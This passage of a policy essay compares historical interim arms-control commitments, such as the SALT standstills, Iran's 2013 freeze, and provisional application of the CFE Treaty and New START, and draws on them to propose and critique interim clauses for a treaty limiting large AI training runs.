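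The most serious dispute concerned a missile that NATO called the SS-25. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, and Moscow had already named a different one. It described the SS-25 as a permitted improvement of a missile from the 1960s. Washington replied that the SS-25 could carry too much weight to qualify. Data radioed from its test flights would have helped to settle this, but the Soviet Union was encrypting much of it. Neither the informal promise nor SALT II itself provided a judge to decide the dispute.

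Reagan announced in May 1986 that American forces would no longer follow the SALT limits. On 28 November the United States exceeded one of them by deploying another B-52 bomber equipped with cruise missiles, ending mutual restraint that had lasted almost seven and a half years. That restraint had continued past the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired. Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being.

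Critics who called the policy a failure argued that the United States had held back while the Soviet Union chose which terms to follow. Defenders pointed out that Soviet factories were producing missiles in large numbers and could have added many more warheads without the limits. Both arguments have some force. The Soviet Union stayed close to several important ceilings, but nobody can say how far it would have exceeded them otherwise, because building more would also have cost money and provoked an American response.

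Such restraint is weak when only one side offers it, as the end of New START shows. The treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had proposed that both countries keep to its limits, but President Trump ignored the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Isachenkov's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026) reports that six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would observe the limits as long as it saw Washington doing the same. In November the leaders of a Russian-led military alliance still regretted that nobody had carried out the proposal, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Either country may stay within the old limits for its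 own reasons, but the United States has made no matching promise that Russia could accuse it of breaking.

### A freeze during negotiations

States can also agree on a freeze before they have a treaty to sign. In November 2013 Iran reached an interim nuclear deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The main agreement was still under negotiation, so Article 18 could not apply.

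Iran promised to stop enriching uranium above 5%, install no more centrifuges and halt the main work on a reactor at Arak. It also promised to dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, the material closest to weapons grade. In return it received limited relief from sanctions, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in the first six months. The money came in instalments, some of which depended on how much of the 20% uranium Iran had diluted. The text called Iran's steps voluntary, and the deal was a political commitment, not a treaty.

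The interim nuclear deal with Iran had better verification than any of the American-Soviet standstills. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had daily access to the two enrichment plants, and their monthly reports confirmed that Iran was carrying out the main measures. In November 2014 they also reported that Iran had fed uranium into an advanced type of centrifuge at a research plant where it had not done so before. The problem came to light within weeks, and Iran stopped soon after American officials objected, whereas the argument about Soviet test yields had lasted for years.

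The freeze began in January 2014 and was meant to last six months, but the parties extended it until the main deal took effect two years later. Critics complained that Iran kept its centrifuges and received money while the negotiators repeatedly missed deadlines. The negotiators had hoped to finish within a year of the interim deal but took almost twenty months. A freeze makes a negotiation somewhat less urgent, but this one also kept Iran from expanding its programme during the talks.

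### How provisional application works

All these promises were separate from the treaties they protected, whereas provisional application uses the treaty's own clauses. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains the practice. The guide is not binding, but the Commission considers most of what it describes to be existing law.

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it is in force for them, through a clause in the treaty, a separate agreement, or a decision at a conference. One state can also declare that it will do so, if the others accept. The International Law Commission says this acceptance must be express, but its own example shows that practice is looser. In 2013 Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the convention has no clause allowing this, and the other states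 merely did not object.

Provisional application can start at signature or on another date the states choose, and it can cover one article or the whole treaty. Unless the states agree otherwise, it is legally binding. A state that breaks a provisionally applied clause is responsible for the breach, just as if the treaty were in force. Its accuser has to show only that it broke the clause, not that the breach would "defeat" the treaty. Rydberg concludes that the interim duty continues alongside the clauses applied early, so a state that applies three articles provisionally must obey those three and also avoid defeating the treaty as a whole.

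A state can easily end provisional application for itself under Article 25, by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The United Nations Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2013) describes a stricter rule proposed in 1962 by Humphrey Waldock, then in charge of the Commission's work on treaties. If entry into force was unreasonably delayed, a state could have given notice and left six months later. Waldock withdrew the proposal after other members expressed doubts. The final article contains no notice period, and the Commission declined to add one in 2021, but states may write one into their agreement.

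Under the guide, a state may also stop applying a treaty provisionally while still planning to ratify it. If one state commits a serious breach, another may suspend the treaty towards that state alone and keep applying it with the rest. Ending provisional application does not cancel rights or obligations that arose beforehand.

### Legislatures and provisional application

Provisional application can oblige a country to carry out a treaty that its legislature has not approved. The International Law Commission warns that it is not a means of bypassing domestic procedures. But once a state has agreed to provisional application, it cannot use its own law as an excuse for disobeying, unless the government broke a fundamental rule about who may give that agreement and the violation was obvious to other states.

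Governments can protect themselves by writing the limits of their domestic law into the agreement. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy, applied provisionally only as far as each signatory's constitution and laws allowed. Even so, in 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia, which had signed but never ratified the treaty, to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for violating the treaty. Russia argued that its law did not allow the government to accept such arbitration without parliament's approval. A Dutch court agreed and annulled the award in 2016, but an appeal court restored it in 2020.

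Other countries give their legislatures a way to end the arrangement. In Switzerland, according to Rydberg, provisional application stops if the government does not send the treaty to parliament within six months. The European Parliament used a cruder method in 2010, when the European Union began applying an agreement that gave American investigators access to data on bank transfers. Parliament asked for a two-week suspension because it had not yet voted. The Council of ministers replied that a suspension would conflict with the duty not to defeat the agreement, an argument Rydberg doubts. Parliament then voted the agreement down, less than two weeks after it began to apply.

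By one scholar's count, only about 3% of the treaties registered with the United Nations since 1945 have applied provisionally. Most of these are agreements between two parties on matters such as trade or air services. There are fewer arms control examples, but they show which parts of a treaty governments are willing to start early.

### Conventional forces in Europe

When the 22 original states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, they brought into force a protocol that applied selected provisions for 12 months. This period would end early if the treaty took effect or a state announced that it would not join, and the states could extend it if they all agreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) includes the articles on exchanging information, on the treaty's consultative group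 and on how a state could retire weapons. It omits Articles IV to VI, which set the ceilings on weapons, and most of the rules on inspections.

The early exchange of information proved useful almost immediately. The dispute over the weapons that Moscow had left out of its count came to light while the other signatories could still refuse to ratify. The protocol did not resolve the dispute, but it gave the states accurate information to argue from and a consultative group in which to pursue the matter.

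The Soviet Union then broke up, and ratification had to wait for its successors. On 10 July 1992 the states, now 29, went much further and agreed to apply the whole treaty, including its ceilings and inspections, for 120 days from 17 July. The Federation of American Scientists' *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) gives the terms. The states would also count every deadline tied to entry into force from 17 July, even after the treaty had formally taken effect. This removed any advantage in ratifying late, because a state that delayed until November would still have to finish destroying its surplus weapons by the same day in 1995 as everyone else.

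Inspections began in July as planned, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992, five days before the 120 days ran out. The treaty gave states 40 months to make their reductions, so applying the ceilings early did not require anyone to meet them at once. The first deadline that could have shown a government was reluctant to disarm came a year after entry into force. The case is therefore stronger evidence that states will start counting and inspecting early than that they will disarm early.

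### New START

The United States and Russia applied parts of New START from the day they signed it, 8 April 2010. They agreed to notify each other of missile launches and of bomber movements in major exercises. Within 45 days, each had to provide diagrams of the sites that inspectors would later visit. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites or other means of observation, and a joint commission could begin handling complaints. The American government's analysis of the treaty, hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, covers every provision applied from signing.

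The list did not include the limits on warheads and launchers. Neither side had to eliminate a weapon during the interval, but if it chose to do so, it had to follow the treaty's procedures. Inspections and regular data exchanges also did not begin until the treaty entered into force. Inspections under the previous treaty, START I, had ended when it expired in December 2009, so for the 14 months until New START took effect, neither country had inspectors at the other's nuclear bases.

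The early provisions ran for ten months without a notable public dispute, but this is weak evidence about whether the two countries would have accepted early limits. The treaty gave them until February 2018 to meet its limits, which both did, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. With seven years to reduce their forces, they had little reason to promise reductions in the first ten months.

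### The Mine Ban Convention

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention took the opposite approach and allowed states to apply its central prohibition early, without its procedures. Under its Article 18 (unrelated to Article 18 of the Vienna Convention), a state may declare that it will provisionally apply the first paragraph of Article 1, which prohibits using, making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. The declaration does not cover the second paragraph, which requires states to destroy the mines they have.

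The mine ban convention lets a state declare that it will comply early when it ratifies or joins, but not when it signs. The clause therefore covers only the wait between a state's ratification and the convention's entry into force for it. That wait was almost 15 months for the first states to ratify and about half a year for later ones. Angola, which was heavily criticized for using mines after it signed, could not have made the declaration while it was only a signatory. By contrast, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 lets states promise when they sign to comply early with its main restrictions on arms exports.

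Only a handful of states used the landmine clause, and no inspectors checked on them. These states had mostly given up mines already, so their declarations probably changed little in practice. A voluntary clause like this one tends to attract the states that would have to change least to follow it.

### Which promises held

| Early commitment | Legal form | How states checked it | How long it lasted | Result |
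|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I standstill | Recorded understanding | Satellites and other national means | 4 months | Kept |
| 150-kiloton test limit | Parallel declarations | Seismic measurements | 14 years 8 months | Probably kept, but long in dispute |
| SALT II limits | Parallel declarations | Satellites and missile signals | 7 years 5 months | Partly kept, until the United States left |
| Iran freeze | Joint political plan | International inspectors | 2 years | Largely kept |
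| Conventional forces, selected provisions | Binding protocol | Exchange of information | 20 months | Applied, with a dispute over Soviet data |
| Conventional forces, whole treaty | Binding agreement | Inspections | 115 days | Applied until entry into force |
| New START, selected provisions | Binding protocol | Notifications and national means | 10 months | Applied without notable dispute |
| Mine ban | Binding declaration by each willing state | No inspectors | Up to 15 months | Few states took part |

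Most of the promises that held best were commitments to stop at a known level, such as the 1972 standstill, the test limit and Iran's freeze on centrifuges. Iran also diluted its uranium, which was a real reduction, but it received payment in return. The Soviet Union did not make the SALT II reductions while the treaty was unratified, and the arms treaties that states applied provisionally did not require large cuts before they entered into force. It is sensible to freeze before ratification and leave large cuts until after, because a government can resume building the day after a treaty fails but cannot quickly replace hundreds of missiles it has destroyed.

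Good verification seems to have mattered more for trust than for compliance. The United States could not measure Soviet tests well. The Soviet Union probably respected the test limit anyway, but the uncertainty damaged trust in the arrangement for years. In Iran's case, on-site inspectors kept a small problem from growing.

Two political declarations outlasted every binding arrangement in the table, but that does not show that legal force is unnecessary. The binding arrangements were short mainly because their treaties entered into force, as intended. Governments also tended to use binding form for modest tasks such as sending notifications, and political form for limits on the weapons themselves. We cannot tell from these cases what would have happened if Washington and Moscow had made the SALT II limits legally binding in 1979.

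The cases are also not a fair sample. Governments usually promise early restraint when they already intend to show it, and historians remember the promises that mattered. Several cases involve the same two rivals, who could watch each other from space and had enough weapons that a few months' delay did not threaten their security. Their governments also controlled the weapons, whereas private companies would carry out most of what an AI treaty restricts. The record is good evidence that rivals can write a clear interim promise and keep it for months or even years, but much weaker evidence that they would do so when either side thought the interval itself might decide who came out ahead.

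## What interim clauses in an AI treaty could say, and the case against them

None of the published drafts of an AI treaty contains an interim promise, so negotiators who wanted one would have to write it almost from scratch. They would need to decide when it starts, what it covers, whether it depends on what rivals do, how to verify compliance, when it lapses and how a state can withdraw.

### When the promise starts

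The simplest rule would bind each state from the day it signs, but this would give the United States and China each a reason to sign second. If the United States signed in March and China in June, American laboratories would have to hold back for three months while Chinese ones did not. A clause could instead bind both countries from the day the second of them signs, and every other state from that day or from its own signature, whichever came later.

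Starting restrictions at signature also moves any rush to the weeks before it. A laboratory that expects the restrictions will try to start its largest training run before signing day. Governments could respond by agreeing to a freeze during negotiations, as Iran and six other states did in 2013, or by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could not sign an ordinary multilateral treaty because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty, as it has done with the principles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors already visit its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. An interim clause could cover Taiwanese chip factories in a similar way, if Beijing tolerated it.

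### What the promise covers

If the clause limits training runs, the level of the limit matters more than the wording. The cap of 10^24 FLOP in the Scher and Miotti drafts would be a poor interim limit, because laboratories would have to stop much of their current work before any legislature had voted. A limit near the largest run on public record, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would only stop larger runs. It would also be much easier to check, because a state would need to hide nearly 130,000 H100-equivalents running at half capacity to break it within 90 days, compared with about 260 for the lower limit.

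States could also promise to give notice of large training runs without promising to forgo them. The Scher draft would require parties to submit all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total computation for any run above 10^22 FLOP. No government would show a rival that much before ratifying. An interim notice could give just the site, start date, planned computation and expected finish date. Other signatories could then tell whether a run had grown beyond its original plan.

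Declaring chip clusters is riskier than it seems, because a government could not take the information back if the treaty failed. The Scher register would list the location of each cluster, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected, and it would be updated at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues note that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable, so a defence ministry would see the register partly as a list of targets. An interim version could therefore begin with the largest sites, which satellites can see anyway.

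The Scher draft would also require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before anyone moved AI chips. That body would not exist yet, but signatories could still promise to record who receives each large shipment, so that scattered chips remain traceable.

Open-weight releases need the strictest rule, because nobody can recall a published model. Such a rule would restrict Chinese developers more, since they publish the strongest open models while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. This difference might help the negotiators, because a training limit would restrict the United States more, and each country could accept one limit in exchange for the other. If states would not accept a ban, they could agree to give the other signatories 60 days' notice before each release, which would leave time to test the model and object.

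### Conditions and checks

Most governments would insist that they could stop complying if a rival broke its promise. One mistaken accusation could then end everyone's restraint. A clause could require the accuser to present its evidence and wait for an answer before it stops complying, but the wait would have to be short. At its August 2026 size and half utilisation, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site could do about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP in two weeks, more than the suggested limit. In the five days that the Scher draft allows for answering a complaint, the site could do about half the limit.

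Until a treaty created inspectors, states would depend mainly on satellites and informants, but people already working inside the laboratories could help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that his company, Anthropic, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles that of employees. They could confirm the size of a training run. A rival government might distrust anyone the company had let in, but it would have more evidence than satellite measurements of the heat from a building's roof.

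### How the promise ends

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. One option he considers for AI is a fixed term, after which the parties vote on an extension. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, and a fixed term could serve as a stopgap while states work out something better. But developers who expect no extension will spend the last months preparing to expand.

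A fixed term suits an interim promise because the promise is meant to be temporary, but negotiators would still have to choose what happens when the term ends. If the promise lapses unless every state renews it, any state can end it by doing nothing. If it continues unless a state objects, a state that wants to end it has to do so openly and take the blame. Automatic renewal protects restraint better, but it also lets a slow legislature delay ratification for years without consequence.

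The proposed notice periods for leaving a treaty in force are four months (Finke), six months (Miotti's draft) and twelve months (the Scher draft). A state that has only signed the treaty is not bound by any of these and can end its duty under Article 18 with a letter. A long notice period in an interim clause would make governments reluctant to sign. It might also lead to more violations, since Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. Three months seems a reasonable compromise. It would give the other signatories time to prepare their own training run, but not to build a new site for it.

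Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches in each side's chip clusters that would let the other side permanently disable the clusters. Governments are unlikely to install such switches for a treaty their legislatures might reject.

### Cut-off dates

A cut-off date discourages rushing without prohibiting anything in the meantime. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It froze each industrialised country's production and use of the main chemicals, CFCs, at their 1986 level and later reduced them. Detailed negotiations began only in December 1986, when the baseline year was almost over. A company that made more CFCs in 1987 or 1988 could sell them, but it could not raise its country's allowance. The cut-off did not stop growth, as world production of the two most common CFCs still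 rose in 1987.

In 2007 the parties did the opposite for HCFCs, a later group of chemicals. They based developing countries' limits on average output in 2009 and 2010, which were still in the future, so any country that produced more in those years got a higher allowance.

The Protocol also made room for plants that were already on the way, mainly for the benefit of the Soviet Union, which was in the middle of a five-year plan. A country could add a plant's output to its 1986 baseline on these conditions:

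- It had begun building the plant, or signed a contract for it, before 16 September 1987, the day the Protocol opened for signature.
- Its national legislation had provided for the plant before 1 January 1987.
- It finished the plant by the end of 1990.
- The extra output did not push its yearly consumption above half a kilogram a person.

An AI treaty could apply the same idea to models. The Scher draft exempts models created before entry into force, which rewards laboratories for finishing large training runs during the interval. If the exemption covered only models finished before talks began, the owner of a newer model above the cap would have to delete it or lock it away when the treaty took effect. Because this rule would be in the treaty itself, no president would have to restrain a company before ratification. But the company could still earn money from the model or publish its weights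 in the meantime, and would have a strong reason to lobby against ratification.

The rule also depends on proving a model's age. Developers could do this with a hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. By the cut-off date, each laboratory would send the treaty's depositary a hash of every model for which it wanted an exemption. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the model. Years later, an inspector could recalculate it and confirm that the file had not changed. A secret model with no registered hash would count as new.

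A cut-off date for data centres matters most if the treaty freezes or halves the number of chips each state may hold. Negotiators could use each state's holdings on a past date and add an allowance for sites already under construction. The allowance would cover Google's Goodnight site but not a site that a government announced after signing. Satellite images can show when contractors cleared the land, but clearing is cheap, and a government could clear a dozen sites just before the date. The Protocol's double test is a better model. A data centre might qualify only if its owner had both ordered the chips and obtained a power connection by the cut-off date.

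A training run in progress needs a similar allowance, limited to the computation planned on the cut-off date.

### Preparatory commissions

Signatories can also use the interval to build the institutions and procedures that a treaty will need. The signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention set up a preparatory commission when they signed in January 1993. Over the next four years in The Hague, its staff drafted inspection procedures, chose equipment and trained inspectors. The first inspections began in June 1997, soon after the convention entered into force. The commission had no power to inspect anyone, and it left some disputed questions to its permanent successor.

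The commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has lasted much longer. The treaty's signatories created it in November 1996 to build a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, of which more than 300 are now working. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and test the air for radioactive material. They detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, the first in 2006, when the network was far from complete. The United States has helped pay for the system throughout, although it has never ratified the treaty. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, so it has held only practice inspections, including a large one in Jordan in 2014.

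An AI commission could begin by agreeing on one way to count operations. Its staff could also train inspectors and test power meters at data centres whose owners volunteered. In the third of Scher and colleagues' hypothetical stages, before the full agreement takes effect, the United States and China test ways of checking what chips are doing. The commission would need to work faster than the one in The Hague, because the Scher draft allows only 120 days for registering chip clusters.

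The test-ban commission shows that verification can work before the treaty it serves enters into force. It may also have made the missing ratifications easier to tolerate, since governments get most of the data anyway. That outcome would be worse for AI, because a register of chips would not stop anyone from using them, whereas a nuclear monitoring network can deter tests by exposing them.

### A sample clause

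The following clause is for a treaty between two leading AI states, A and B, which enters into force 60 days after both have ratified it:

> Once A and B have both signed, each shall use its existing legal powers to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from starting a training run above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or publishing the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Within 30 days, each shall declare all runs in progress above the first limit and all sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Runs started before 1 January 2027 may continue to their declared size. Either state may suspend these duties if the other breaches them. The duties end when the treaty enters into force, 18 months after the second signature unless renewed, or 90 days after either state gives notice of leaving.

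The limit for publishing is lower because a release is permanent. The words "existing legal powers" are there for countries like the United States, whose president probably could not promise to stop private training without a new law.

Suppose a company in A has started a very large run on 400,000 H100-equivalents at half utilisation, and A's legislature is slow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | A's company starts a run with a planned size of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the limit |
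| 1 January 2027 | Cut-off date |
| 1 March 2027 | A signs |
| 15 March 2027 | B signs and the clause takes effect, with the run about four-fifths complete |
| 5 April 2027 | The run reaches its planned size |
| 14 April 2027 | Declarations are due |
| 20 June 2027 | B ratifies |
| 15 September 2028 | The clause lapses unless A and B renew it |
| 10 January 2029 | A ratifies |
| 11 March 2029 | The treaty enters into force |

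The run is lawful because it started before the cut-off date, but the clause has a drafting mistake. A can wait until 14 April to declare runs "in progress". This one will have finished by then, so A never has to report it. The company could also use the delay to extend the run. If it persuaded A to declare a size of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, it could keep training until 2 June. The clause should require each state to declare its runs on the day it signs, at the size planned on the cut-off date, with budgets or chip reservations as evidence.

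B would also notice that the allowance helps only A. If a company in B had planned a similar run for May 2027, B's government would have to use whatever powers it had to stop that run. The Montreal Protocol capped its allowance for unfinished plants, and B's negotiators would probably want a cap here too. They might instead demand that A store its new model unused until the treaty took effect, or that B be allowed one run of the same size.

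Another problem is that B, having ratified by June 2027, has to hold back for another 21 months while A's legislature deliberates. If B refuses to renew the clause in September 2028, it will have 177 days before the treaty's own cap applies. With a million H100-equivalents at half utilisation, it could do about 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, or 15 times the limit. Article 18 would still apply to B, but it would probably not prevent a training run that posed no special danger. Renewing the clause six months at a time would let B put pressure on A without ending the arrangement.

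If both states renewed the clause and had enough legal power to carry it out, the largest run during the two years would be the one already under way at signature. Without the clause, the largest runs would be about 25 times bigger by March 2029 than in March 2027 if training kept growing fivefold a year. But if A's only relevant law controlled exports, A could let a company start a new run without breaching the clause, so B should ask for a list of A's powers before it signs.

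### The case against interim clauses

An interim clause gives negotiators more to argue about, and nothing restrains anyone until they finish. If the clause added three months to the talks and training kept growing at its recent rate, the largest training runs would grow by about 50% in that time. Negotiators could agree on a short clause faster. The American and Soviet delegations settled the principle of their 1972 standstill in two weeks, mostly by borrowing the prohibitions already in the treaties. A clause with its own limits and declarations would take longer, and some governments might refuse to sign if signing meant holding back at once. Negotiators could accommodate them by putting the clause in a separate protocol, as the signatories of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces did.

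The leading state has a better reason to object, because a freeze disadvantages it most even if everybody obeys. If American companies have reached the limit and Chinese ones are seven months behind, the Chinese companies can keep training larger models until they reach it too, while the American ones have to rely on better methods and data. Amodei favours slowing down, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The American government is further than he is from accepting such a freeze. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

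The treaty itself would place the same burden on the leader for longer, so a government that could not accept that burden in the interim should not sign. The leader could also ask for something in return, such as the limit on open-weight releases. But only a government that already fears what it or its rival might build will find these answers persuasive.

Critics are also right that nobody can yet fully verify such a clause. The high limit helps against secret sites, because a state would have to hide a large number of chips to break it. It helps little at declared sites, where it is hard to tell training from ordinary use. Waiting for perfect verification would mean no restraint during the interval. But a government that distrusts its rival will want a clause it can leave quickly, and such a clause provides less security.

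Lawyers also warn that if an interim clause lists what signatories must avoid, a government can argue that anything not listed is allowed, even if it would defeat the treaty's purpose. Drafters can reduce this risk by adding that the clause does not limit any duty under Article 18. This may not settle every argument, but that matters little, since Article 18 on its own probably prohibits only a few extreme acts.

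A treaty could avoid the interval by binding states as soon as they sign, but the American president would then be committing private companies to a training cap before the Senate or Congress had agreed. Or it could enter into force after any two ratifications, as Miotti proposes. But if China and Brazil ratified first, the treaty would bind China and not the United States, and China would need six months to withdraw if the United States then lost interest. Neither rival would want to ratify first on those terms. Requiring both China and the United States to ratify would solve this, but it would bring back the interval and the need for an interim clause.

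### Restraint outside a treaty in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, no government had an AI training cap to sign, but companies and politicians offered other forms of restraint. None of these legally requires anyone to limit training.

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | In effect | Nothing binding; the company can change its mind |
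| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal to other laboratories | Nothing until they agree |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies and the president | Controls, audits and board oversight, as a voluntary promise |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal to other governments | Nothing until they adopt a text |

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. It will extend the delay if its progress is not good enough by January (Faisal,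 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). It has also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

This is good evidence that a leading laboratory can postpone a very large run at short notice, which would make it harder for others to call an interim limit impractical. But Anthropic set no limit on the run's eventual size, and no competitor has to match the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a longer unilateral delay would seriously weaken a company's competitive position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate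 itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Amodei's essay also outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments and audits, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. If Congress passed something like it, the American government would have more of the "existing legal powers" that the sample clause relies on.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. In the post, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.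 This statement of principle sets no deadline or numerical limit that a laboratory could violate.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of ten means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Unlike a count of FLOP, perplexity would reflect gains from better methods as well as from larger runs. But nobody can measure it until a model is at least partly trained, so governments could not use it to determine in advance whether a planned run was lawful. States would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of every developer's training data.

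On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company could comply with all four layers while training the largest model in history. The accord might still help a future treaty, because auditors who already check a company's controls could also check what it declares about its training runs.

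Britain has proposed the only one of these initiatives aimed mainly at governments. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The announced topics do not include a limit on training. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which need no ratification and take effect as soon as the leaders agree. They could put a standstill in such a declaration before anyone had drafted a treaty, but Britain would need the agreement of the United States, which is a G20 member.
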